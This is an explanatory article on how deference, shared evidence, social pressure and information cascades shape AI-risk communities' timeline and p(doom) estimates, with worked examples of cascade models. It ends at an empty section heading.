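# Deference and information cascades in AI-risk communities' estimates of timelines and doom

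## What are AI timelines, doom estimates, deference and information cascades?

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI of some stated level will arrive. In conversation, people usually give only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These estimates circulate most in three overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time; rationalists, who study how to reason and forecast better; and AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Their main public forums are the EA Forum and LessWrong. Critics, many of them members of these communities, suspect that most people there borrow their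 numbers from a few prominent figures, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Five of those figures come up constantly.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the Sequences, the essays around which LessWrong grew up. He argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone.
- Ajeya Cotra wrote the "bio anchors" report of 2020, which forecasts transformative AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, as Cotra (2026) mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.
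- Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its pace was close to his own median when the writing began, according to his colleague Eli Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).
- Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before he moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he was working when Filan (2021) interviewed him. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)
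- Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and his essays brought the case for taking AI seriously to many effective altruists.

### What a number answers

Suppose a visitor to a research institute asks five colleagues there, Ana, Bram, Chloe, Dev and Emil, when "real" AI will arrive, and they all say "2032". The visitor should check whether they all mean the same thing before asking why they agree.

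Ana may mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Bram may mean transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Chloe may mean a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says is reached when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that update, Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The same forecasters use "AGI" for a more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So Chloe could say 2032 and expect Ana's AGI years later.

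The choice of milestone can change whom a person seems to agree with. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed his views between Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's, closer to Kokotajlo's on a superhuman coder and closer to Lifland's on superintelligence. After rechecking his numbers, he found he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and the expert-level milestone.

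Timeline estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. In August 2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that its forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. Their forecasts from then on were conditional on AI moving as fast as is technically feasible. A small team that publishes its model left this question open for months, so someone who hears only "2032" in conversation can learn very little about what the date assumes.

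A median also hides the spread. One forecaster on that team thought the model's output for the arrival of the Automated Coder was too confident. He lowered the probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His median still falls before 2030, so someone who heard only the median would not know that he had roughly doubled the chance that it has not arrived by January 2035, from about 10% to 20%.

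P(doom) is even more ambiguous. Christiano once published estimates for several versions of the question together. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) lays them out as follows, with "powerful AI" meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
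| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover; 9% through other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | the 22% and the 9% above; 15% through other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

Any of 20%, 22% and 46% could be cited as "Christiano's p(doom)". On a podcast, he also gave a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used only the top of that range in its headline.

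The time limit on an estimate matters as much as the event it describes. In January 2026, Cotra put 0.5% on an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of that year, and 10% on near-full automation of AI research by then. Her 0.5% does not necessarily conflict with Christiano's 46%, because it covers only one year and one kind of disaster. She warned that the chance of extreme outcomes by 2028, 2030 or 2032 was a separate matter.

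Isaac King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that some people give the overall chance of doom, while others give the chance assuming AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI this century is 50% likely, and doom 40% likely if it comes, can truthfully answer "40%" or "20%". People also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an EA Forum post, raises the case where AI takes control away from humanity while human welfare rises fast, which many who think about the very long run would call an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Yudkowsky has urged people to stop using the term, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that it slides between takeover, extinction and the loss of all value. Very different p(doom) figures may therefore reflect only different definitions, and people who report the same figure may still disagree about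 nearly everything.

### Deference, in three senses

Deference means changing one's estimate because of what another person believes, rather than their reasons for believing it. EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* adds that a person can defer even after hearing the reasons and finding them unpersuasive. Aaron Mai noted in a comment on Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that the word covers several things. A person might adopt someone else's probability, move towards it, or treat it as evidence for the view that the other person leans towards.

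Deferring to someone who thinks a claim is probably true can make a person less confident in it. Suppose Ana thinks AGI by 2040 is 80% likely, and a researcher she respects tells her 60%. Most people would take 60% as support for AGI by 2040, but Ana's estimate falls to 60% if she adopts the researcher's, or to perhaps 70% if she only moves towards it.

If Ana treats the researcher's 60% as evidence, her estimate goes up. Mai cited a rule for this case, which is to multiply the odds. Ana's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, the researcher's 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the product is 6 to 1, or about 86%. The rule comes from the odds form of Bayes' theorem, where new odds equal old odds times the strength of the new evidence. If the researcher started from even odds and reached 1.5 to 1, then 1.5 measures the strength of whatever the researcher learned, and Ana can multiply her own odds by it. This works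 only if the researcher learned something Ana did not know. If they both read the same report, multiplying counts it twice.

Mai at first thought that formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief, used "deference" only for adopting someone else's probability outright, but he withdrew that after a few minutes of checking. Clarke thought the forum's usage came closest to treating an opinion as evidence. In practice, people often move part of the way toward someone else's estimate, though few say so as openly as Kokotajlo did. One input to his August 2026 forecast was the time it takes for AI's boost to coding speed to double. Survey evidence pointed to roughly three and a half months, but he used five because, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he was "partly deferring" to two researchers who thought the doubling was slower.

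Someone who changes their mind because they find an argument good is not deferring, as a commenter on Clarke's post pointed out. But persuasion and deference can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter, Emrik, described listeners who hear that AI is some number of years away "because XYZ technical reasons" and believe they are weighing the reasons, when they are mostly using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often. Listeners also rarely hear the counterarguments that the speaker left out.

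The communities keep the two apart mainly with a pair of terms. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from their own assessment of the arguments, setting aside what others believe, while an all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the need for such a term came up on a blog in 2008 and Yudkowsky suggested the name. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) explains that an independent impression can draw on other people's reasons for a view, but not on the mere fact that they hold it. His own independent impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction, but few people who have thought long about such risks agree, so he moves his view towards theirs and uses the result to guide his career. He still sometimes reports his independent impression, and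 says which of the two he is reporting, because otherwise the community could end up "overly certain and homogenous".

Suppose Bram's independent impression is 2045 and his all-things-considered view, after listening to Ana, is 2032. He could honestly give the visitor either number, but the visitor would learn something beyond what Ana has already supplied only from 2045. Several readers of Aird's post doubted that people can keep the two numbers separate for long, since a belief adopted from someone else starts to feel like one's own. The AI Futures forecasters also use "all-things-considered" differently, mostly to mean that they have adjusted for whatever their model leaves out, and those adjustments may not involve other people's opinions.

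### Five ways to arrive at 2032

Suppose the colleagues do mean the same thing by 2032. Their agreement could have come about in at least five ways, and its strength as evidence would be different in each.

An **information cascade** can start when Ana studies the question for a month and announces 2032. Bram's own reading pointed to 2045, but Ana has plainly worked harder on it, so he says 2032. Chloe leaned towards 2050, but she drops that view because two colleagues agree on 2032. Dev and Emil then have even better grounds for following. Each step may be reasonable, and economists have a formal model in which it is. But Bram and Chloe never share what they knew, so if Ana was wrong, nobody will learn it from them. LessWrong's *Information Cascades* uses the term more loosely, for any self-reinforcing community opinion that grows out of people updating on one another's beliefs.

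**Double counting** is a mistake by the listener. Even if Bram, Chloe, Dev and Emil openly say they took the date from Ana, a visitor who tallies five estimates for 2032 has counted Ana five times, and may then become the sixth person to repeat the date. Cotton-Barratt (2022) argues in *Deferring* that the danger is not knowing when others are deferring, because then nobody can tell how many people reached the view independently. Clarke's post makes this criticism of AI timelines in particular.

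Evan Gaensbauer, commenting under that post, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He traced the claim through a couple of those people to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. This account relies on Gaensbauer's memory, and he had forgotten what the threshold was, though he remembered that Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Even when a claim is true, repeated reports of it that rest on one source are not separate reasons to believe it.

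The five colleagues may agree because of **shared evidence**, without anyone having deferred. Each may have extended the line on the same public graph and got 2032. In 2026 the obvious candidate was METR's chart of the length of task that AI systems can complete. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses "that METR graph" as one of its main pieces of evidence, along with AI companies' revenue, and the AI Futures Project called the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By August the same forecasters described "huge weaknesses" in the method they had built on the chart, including that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. People who read a good graph correctly should agree, but if the graph is misleading, all five will share the resulting error even if they did their calculations independently.

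**Social pressure.** Bram says 2032 because 2045 sounds naive at this institute, but unlike in the cascade, he still believes 2045. King claims that many people now use a high p(doom) to signal belonging, though he labels his whole post speculation informed by arguments on Twitter. Cotton-Barratt describes a subtler version. Senior people like it when juniors reach their view, since it looks like a sign of good judgement, and this gives juniors a reason to present the senior view as their own. He also separates deferring because someone knows better from deferring to authority, as when an employee follows the boss's plan. The second can turn into the first. For example, Dev plans his work around 2032 because his manager does, and a year later he believes it. People can also conform by rejecting the views of particular outsiders. In a comment on Clarke's post, Geoffrey Miller called this "anti-deference"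 and gave the example of safety researchers who might grow *more* confident that AGI is near because Gary Marcus, a known sceptic, says it is not.

**Selection of who joins.** The institute studies risks from imminent AI, so people who expect AI in 2070 mostly work somewhere else. Emrik compared this to asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. They may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. We can't tell which from the percentages, and the same doubt applies to specialists in AI risk.

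Selection is also the hardest of the five to detect from inside the group. A secret ballot would reveal Bram's 2045 estimate if he had been hiding it, and asking for independent impressions might recover it if he had adopted Ana's date instead. Asking each person where their number came from would stop the visitor from counting Ana's estimate five times. But if the institute attracted only people who already expected AI around 2032, they would still give that date in response to all of these questions, and the visitor would have to ask people who never applied.

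## Who says the estimates are borrowed, and which way is the error said to run?

Clarke observed that by October 2022 it had become fashionable to ask people for their AI timelines and to have an answer ready. He suspected that few of those who answered had formed an independent impression. If so, everyone was treating everyone else's number as an independent assessment, when all the community's knowledge of the subject might come from the same ten or so people. The figure of ten was illustrative.

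Clarke feared four effects. People would hold their timelines too firmly, believing they had more evidence than they did. The community could believe it had largely settled the question because it heard the same views repeatedly. Groups that mostly talk among themselves could converge on a date for no good reason, though he added that it can be useful for different groups to work from different assumptions. And people would defer badly, since they don't have to check that their method of deferring makes sense if they never say what it is.

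All four could happen even if the ten people were exactly right. Clarke did not claim that the dates were too early or too late. His complaint holds only if few people have made their own assessment and the rest forget this when they count opinions. He launched a survey alongside the post to find out whom people deferred to.

In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer offered some evidence that people do lose track. He had spent the previous year asking people about their timelines. They didn't volunteer whom they were deferring to, and mostly didn't answer when he asked. Hardly anyone even told him they were too busy or pointed him to a website. He lives outside the San Francisco Bay Area and had most of these conversations online, where he thought people might find a long exchange tedious, so some who didn't answer may still have had reasons for their timelines. He recalled that in a similar episode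 in 2018, almost nobody "could or would explain their reasoning". Only the people who couldn't, rather than wouldn't, are clear examples of what Clarke suspected. Gaensbauer thought that Yudkowsky, Cotra and Hassabis deserved attention because each had a process for reaching their views. He wanted more people to learn those processes, and guessed that the three would prefer people to put less faith in them.

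Emrik, who had warned that technical arguments often work as disguised testimony, also gave a personal example. When reading Yudkowsky's Sequences in 2014–15, Emrik found the argument about unfriendly AI sensible, but was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because he was plainly so much smarter. By 2022 Emrik expected AI sooner than before, partly from noticing some quick improvements that AI developers could make, and partly from hearing several people, including Yudkowsky, say that AI was near, for reasons Emrik had to infer.

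Emrik also explained why a borrowed number might be hard to shift. Some forecasts come from a model with "gears", meaning that the forecaster can name things in the world that, if they changed, would change the forecast. A person who discards such a model to adopt a better-informed friend's date may well be more accurate at first, but no longer knows what would count as evidence against the date and has to wait for the friend to change it.

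### Celebrity, money and one man's word

Clarke left open whether the ten people deserved their influence. David Thorstad, a philosopher who had worked for several years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, addressed that question in April 2023. He argued that members of the effective altruism community are far more likely to read and believe a few celebrities, though he granted that the movement is in many ways egalitarian, since anyone can post on the EA Forum and get a hearing. He worried that this deference lets weak claims pass unchallenged, makes opinion converge too early, and leads writers to cite an authority's opinion as though it were research.

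Thorstad also doubted that all the celebrities had earned their standing. He accused Yudkowsky, his example, of a record of overblown and inaccurate predictions, a complaint Ben Garfinkel had made at length the year before. Thorstad noted that people still took Yudkowsky seriously when he declared that humanity had lost the fight against AI and should focus on dying with dignity.

Thorstad also worried about the influence of money. Effective altruist funders had offered $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about AI risk, and $100,000 for papers at a single conference symposium. He thought that spending on this scale gives a topic prestige, draws researchers to it, and tilts published opinion towards what funders already believe. Some researchers may flatter their funders on purpose, but the tilt can also arise innocently, when funders back work they find sensible. Published work then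 looks more unanimous than the profession is, even though nobody has deferred to anyone.

He also noted that much of this writing appears in blog posts and commissioned reports, where reviewers often share the authors' outlook and have no power to reject anything. If these pieces mostly cite one another, he argued, a reader who follows the footnotes may mistake a small circle of like-minded authors for a consensus.

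This version of the charge holds only if members believe prominent people more than their reasons warrant and funding depends on opinions as well as quality. Thorstad presented all of this as a sketch of topics he planned to cover later. The prizes are real, but the size of their effect on anyone's estimate is still a guess.

Most of the critics who attacked short timelines in 2025 should not be counted as saying that the estimates are borrowed. One cognitive scientist, who had been writing against effective altruists' views on AI since 2018, replied that year to a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He objected to its growth rates, its use of benchmarks and its neglect of slow real-world adoption. He may be right about all three, but people can misread benchmarks without deferring to one another. Critics can also make a community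 sound more uniform than it is. The cognitive scientist placed the paper within a "mainstream view" that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, but one of its authors answered that it didn't argue for that date and that he thought the date unlikely on a demanding definition of AGI.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (Bouchard, 2025) is also mostly about AI itself. Bouchard predicts that a bubble in AI investment will burst, and hopes that effective altruists will then rethink their belief in imminent AGI. A commenter called Jason separated two complaints in the post: that the dangers are too remote to deserve so much attention, and that the community has reasoned worse about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Someone could accept the second complaint and still want to keep every AI safety programme running.

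In the post, Bouchard mentions deference briefly, when addressing people who know little about AI and trust that the community is probably right. In the comments, Bouchard goes much further, claiming that LessWrong teaches its readers to distrust universities, journalists and mainstream science and to revere LessWrong instead, until they judge a claim by whether Yudkowsky says it is true.

If that claim were right, community members' estimates should move when Yudkowsky's do and not change when anyone else presents evidence. The claim covers thousands of people, but Bouchard supports it with some stories about LessWrong and a comparison with QAnon, which don't show how many people reason this way. Another complaint in the same post suggests that members don't simply believe whatever respected figures tell them. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, had calculated that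 one more large jump in ability through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would take about a million times more total training compute. Bouchard cannot understand why so few people took notice, and says that everyone in the community respects Ord.

David Mathers, who was in Oxford during effective altruism's early days, replied that Bouchard had picked the wrong source. He credited the movement's interest in AI largely to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose Future of Humanity Institute was down the corridor from the founders. He remembered people discussing AI as possibly the most important cause by 2014. Yudkowsky may have influenced Bostrom, or the reverse, but Mathers couldn't tell which. His reply corrects Bouchard's history more than it defends the movement, since it still traces much of the interest in AI to one influential man.

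His better point was that people can have reason to work on AI without believing it will probably arrive soon. Many effective altruists work on it because even a small chance of its arriving soon seems worth preparing for. Someone who reasons this way could start from the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 that MacAskill cited in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, and wouldn't need to borrow a frighteningly early date from LessWrong.

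Another commenter, Linch, thought the discussion of origins was beside the point because effective altruists think AGI reasonably likely on the best available evidence. Linch compared explaining the belief by who met whom in Oxford to explaining Google's reliance on advertising by listing the companies it bought, when the economics of internet search would have led Google there anyway. By 2025, Linch argued, anyone who could read a graph would take AI seriously without having heard of Bostrom or LessWrong. Bouchard thought people were misreading the graphs, and answered that a belief can be explained both by how someone came to hold it and by the evidence for it. A woman may accept evolution because she learned it at school, and evolution may also be correct.

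Linch's claim covers the community's estimates only "within an order of magnitude or so", a range wide enough to include both 5% and 50%. Linch allowed that more specific beliefs might have come out differently under other influences. The evidence could easily be strong enough to make everyone take AI seriously, while a few prominent people determined whether the usual timeline estimate was 2032 or 2050.

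### Do borrowed estimates run early or late?

Bouchard plainly thinks that misplaced trust makes AI seem nearer than it is, and Thorstad's example of Yudkowsky suggests a similar worry that it makes AI seem more dangerous than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued the reverse. In a LessWrong exchange a few years before *AI 2027*, he called timelines of 20 years or more "long". Another commenter objected that the most thorough investigation available, Cotra's, put the median about 35 years away, and that surveys of machine learning experts gave even later dates. The commenter said that treating 20 years as long implied a consensus nobody had defended in public, and feared an information cascade.

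Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a serious problem, and said they were one of the main reasons people's timelines were as *long* as they were. The two settled the original quarrel by agreeing to use numbers instead of the words "short" and "long".

His main evidence was a poll. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, had asked readers to imagine that in 2016 a fairy made every computer a trillion times faster, and to estimate how likely it is that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) This amounts to asking whether 10^35 arithmetic operations would be enough to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra's best guess implied an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo's inside view was 99%, but he answered 90% to allow for unknowns and for the judgement of others.

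The poll asked for a probability, which has to be converted to a date. Kokotajlo worked through an example in which someone answers 80%. Cotra's distribution puts 50% of its probability at or below 10^35 operations, so raising that to 80% multiplies all the probability below that mark by 1.6. Her old 30% mark becomes the 48% mark, which is nearly the new median. Her 30% mark fell a little after 2040 and her median a little after 2050, so the change moves the median about ten years earlier.

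The same arithmetic shows how much Kokotajlo's own caution affected his median. At 99%, his median would be at about Cotra's 25% mark, and at 90% it would be at about her 28% mark, a difference of roughly a year on her curve. The method is crude, and Kokotajlo warned that it understates how far the dates should move, because it leaves an implausible cliff in the distribution at 10^35. Still, his deference seems to have moved his median only a little, in the direction he described.

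He later recalled that readers' inside views had implied clearly shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views. He gave no figures for the gap and called it weak evidence, which seems right because the poll defined an inside view as one that ignores unknown unknowns and biases as well as peer disagreement. Someone who starts at 99% and makes any allowance for being wrong can only go down, which means later dates, even if they haven't considered anyone else's opinion.

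The respondents were also an unusual group. Kokotajlo had expected some answers of 10% or 20% and a larger cluster around 50%, and was surprised that nearly everyone agreed with him. Afterwards he talked to several people who would have answered below 80%, and one person he asked directly said 70%. The poll results were visible while the discussion was still going on, and he pointed a critic in the comments to them. Later respondents may therefore have seen earlier answers before giving their own, which makes the poll a poor measure of people's independent views.

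Kokotajlo also borrowed part of his forecast. To turn the compute estimate into a date, he needed estimates of how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast companies would raise their spending. In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he said he mostly deferred to Cotra on both. So his median and hers shared some inputs, even though they differed by a decade. Anyone who averaged the two would count her view of hardware prices twice.

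Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has given similar testimony more recently. Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can pin down when transformative AI will arrive, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Greenblatt commented that he put about 25% on full automation of AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said he usually states figures close to his non-deferring view to avoid setting off cascades. Deferring to others would make his distribution a bit wider and his median a bit later, but would also raise his probability on very early dates, so deference can pull even one person's estimate in both directions. He thought the difference was small, and said he couldn't fully separate the two views because his own had developed through conversations with many people.

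Greenblatt's habit matters because others rely on him. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to him and to engineers like him at Redwood and METR. If his published figures already included some deference to her, she would be partly deferring to her own opinion.

Both men say that deference makes their timelines longer, and both expect AI sooner than most people do. Deference should have this effect on anyone at the early end of a group. Suppose the independent impressions of the five colleagues at the research institute are 2032 for Ana, 2040 for Dev, 2045 for Bram, 2050 for Chloe and 2058 for Emil, which average to 2045. If each of them moves halfway to the average, the average stays the same, but Ana's estimate moves to the middle of 2038 and Emil's to the middle of 2051. Ana can then truthfully report that deference lengthened her timeline, and Emil that it shortened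 his.

Now suppose that the other four trust Ana most, and each moves halfway to her date while she stays where she is. The average falls by six and a half years. Deference shifts a group's average when people give some members more weight than others, and the direction depends on where the trusted members stand. (Whether the shift is a mistake depends on whether Ana is right.)

Kokotajlo and the critics of 2025 could both be correct about their own time, because deference could have produced errors in opposite directions within five years. When Kokotajlo complained, the most thorough public estimate was Cotra's, with a median around 2050, and people whose own impressions were earlier would have moved their estimates later by deferring to it. By 2025 a critic could describe human-level AI by 2030 as the mainstream view among effective altruists, and anyone who started with a later estimate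 would have moved it earlier by deferring to that view.

### What people leave out in public

Kokotajlo had two other arguments, both about what people are willing to say. He thought that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet about it, or were vague about their reasons, because they feared that a detailed argument might help someone build dangerous AI. For the same reason, he was uneasy about sketching possible AGI designs in the fairy post, and chose a trillionfold increase in computing partly because designs for a millionfold increase would have been riskier to publish. He also thought that outsiders regard early dates as crazier than late ones. If both are true, someone who defers to the opinions they hear is deferring to a sample skewed toward later dates.

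After two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, a commenter on the EA Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years. The commenter also thought that people with less alarming estimates might be more willing to publish them. Both effects would make public estimates too low. But this is one person's recollection of two conversations, and someone talking to worried AI safety researchers might well give a higher number.

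A few private estimates can also be compared with public ones. In 2017, someone asked well-known staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, and the middle of that list is 2034, then 17 years away. Mathers remembered Oxford's effective altruists as cautious in print, and *What We Owe the Future* still said in 2022 that AGI might be more than 50 years away.

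That fits Kokotajlo's suspicion that early dates stayed out of public view, although there is no evidence that anyone drew one curve and published another. The numbers also fit Clarke's suspicion, since five of the eight medians fall between 2032 and 2035 and came from people who worked at the same institute. Those people may have influenced one another or interpreted the same evidence the same way.

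Geoffrey Miller's "anti-deference", in which a sceptic's denial makes people surer of the claim, would push estimates the other way. It is rarely good reasoning. If Gary Marcus would call AGI distant whatever the evidence showed, hearing him say so should not change anyone's estimate. It should move people towards earlier dates only if he is more likely to say it when AGI is near, which would require his record to be worse than guessing.

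Miller also described a less overt form, in which the community ignores whole fields that have few ties to it, without necessarily being hostile to them. His examples range from cognitive science and evolutionary psychology to electrical engineering and corporate intellectual property law. If those fields hold reasons to expect delay, forecasts that leave them out will be too early.

He gave no measurements of either form. Bouchard gives one anecdote that fits. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, said that useful AI agents were about a decade away. According to Bouchard, others had said much the same, but this time people in the community were startled because they already listened to Karpathy.

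### Do careful leaders answer the charge?

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works at the research organisation Forethought, used to share some of these doubts. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* he recalls wondering if ideas such as the danger from AI had spread because they were catchy. Meeting the movement's leaders reassured him. He writes that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work and that many people scrutinised its arguments before publication. When he brought MacAskill a philosophical argument he had been considering for days, MacAskill would immediately raise strong objections he had never thought of. He says Ord has produced all the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion while thinking one reasonably likely. He concludes that when either man makes a claim in a talk, listeners should treat it as an expert's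 considered view.

He works among the people he is praising and may have seen them at their best, but he has also watched them reason, which most of their critics haven't. If he is right, he has a good answer, at least for these two, to Thorstad's worry that some celebrities don't deserve their standing. He doesn't vouch for Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo, whose names come up much more often in arguments about timelines.

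His account does less to answer Clarke. Careful checking makes an estimate more trustworthy and may well justify deferring to it, but people who adopt that estimate don't produce a new one, however many of them there are. *What We Owe the Future* was carefully vetted, but according to Mathers, it cites Cotra's bio anchors report as evidence that AGI might come soon, and its 8% figure for 2036 comes from another report by Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked when she wrote hers. A reader who had already heard Cotra's forecast and then found MacAskill taking early AGI seriously too could easily have counted her forecast twice.

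## How can many people repeating one estimate look like many pieces of evidence?

In 1992, economists published two separate models in which sensible people, each with some evidence of their own, all settle on a wrong answer because they watch one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "cascade", and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) called it herd behavior. According to Welch's lecture slides, *IC* (2023), neither side knew of the other's work.

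In Banerjee's example, a hundred people are choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, and all of them know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip had been, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did, and so does everyone after them. All hundred end up at A, though their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

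### Why two matching answers can be enough

In the model of Bikhchandani and his co-authors, it takes little agreement to start a cascade. Suppose the five colleagues at the research institute must take turns saying publicly whether AGI will arrive before 2035. They all start at even odds. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer with probability *p*, here 60%, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Anyone still at even odds when their turn comes flips a coin.

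Ana answers first and has only her own evidence, so her answer reveals it. Suppose she says yes. Bram says yes too if his evidence agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin.

Chloe hears two yeses, so she knows that Ana's evidence pointed to yes and that Bram's probably did. If yes is the right answer, the chance of hearing two yeses is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½), or 48%. If no is right, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½), or 28%. The odds in favour of yes are 48 to 28, a 63% chance that yes is right. If Chloe's own evidence points to no, it cuts those odds by a third, to 32 to 28. Yes still has a 53% chance of being right, so she says yes.

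Since Chloe would have said yes either way, Dev learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same choice she did and also says yes, and so do Emil and everyone after him.

If Ana and Bram had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out and Chloe would have been in the position of a first speaker. Each pair therefore either starts a cascade or leaves the next pair to begin again. When yes is right, a pair starts a correct cascade 48% of the time, a wrong one 28% of the time, and none 24% of the time. The eventual cascade is right in 48 cases out of every 76, or about 63%. For any *p*, the formula is

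p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The chance that no cascade starts among ten people is 0.24⁵, or less than one in a thousand.

A person who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time. Hearing the others adds only about three percentage points, however many of them there are. But if 101 people wrote down their answers separately, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The people in the cascade have just as much evidence between them, but almost none of it reaches anyone else. In their review of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that in this model, watching others' choices always improves accuracy by less than half as much as seeing their evidence would.

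The order in which people speak can also reverse the group's answer. If the first two people have evidence for yes and the next two have evidence for no, everyone says yes, but if the same four people speak in the opposite order, everyone says no.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ana's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. When Bram's evidence conflicts with Ana's, he now follows her instead of flipping a coin, and so does everyone else. Because the group relies on her evidence alone, it is right 61% of the time instead of 63%. If Ana were right 90% of the time, people would do well to follow her. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judge from settling a case by speaking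 first.

Knowing about cascades doesn't always help people escape them. In *Logical Models of Informational Cascades*, Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013) used a formal logic of knowledge and found that even people with unlimited ability to reason about one another's reasoning could form a cascade. Dev may realise that Chloe's answer gave him no new evidence, but yes is still his best guess. If he answered from his own evidence alone, he would help Emil but be wrong more often himself. Banerjee found that a group could gain from making some members use only their own information, which is also the best argument for asking people for their independent impressions.

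This cascade can happen without anyone in it being overconfident. After a thousand people have said yes, Emil can still work out that their answers justify only 63% confidence, because only the first two are informative. A visitor who hears the thousand answers makes a mistake if they count them as a thousand separate judgements.

### Cascades should break easily

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little contrary evidence should break it. Suppose that after the thousandth yes, someone publishes a report whose answer is no and which is right 60% of the time, no better than one person's private evidence. The odds for yes fall to 32 to 28. If the next speaker's own evidence also points to no, her estimate for yes falls to about 43%, and she says no. Her answer depends on her evidence again, so the people after her can learn from it.

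Social pressure should be harder to reverse than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on punishment, or on a preference for being like others, gets harder to break as more people join in. If a community's estimates shift quickly after a modest piece of public evidence appears, social pressure is therefore somewhat less likely to be the explanation. The shift doesn't prove there was a cascade, because people who weigh evidence well will also change their minds.

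Even the suspicion that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In one example from the 2021 review, after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. The chance that the right answer is now different is only 5%, but the group reverses its choice more than 9% of the time. In a field like AI, where new systems keep arriving, a group in a cascade could change its mind nearly twice as often as it should.

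### What people did in the laboratory

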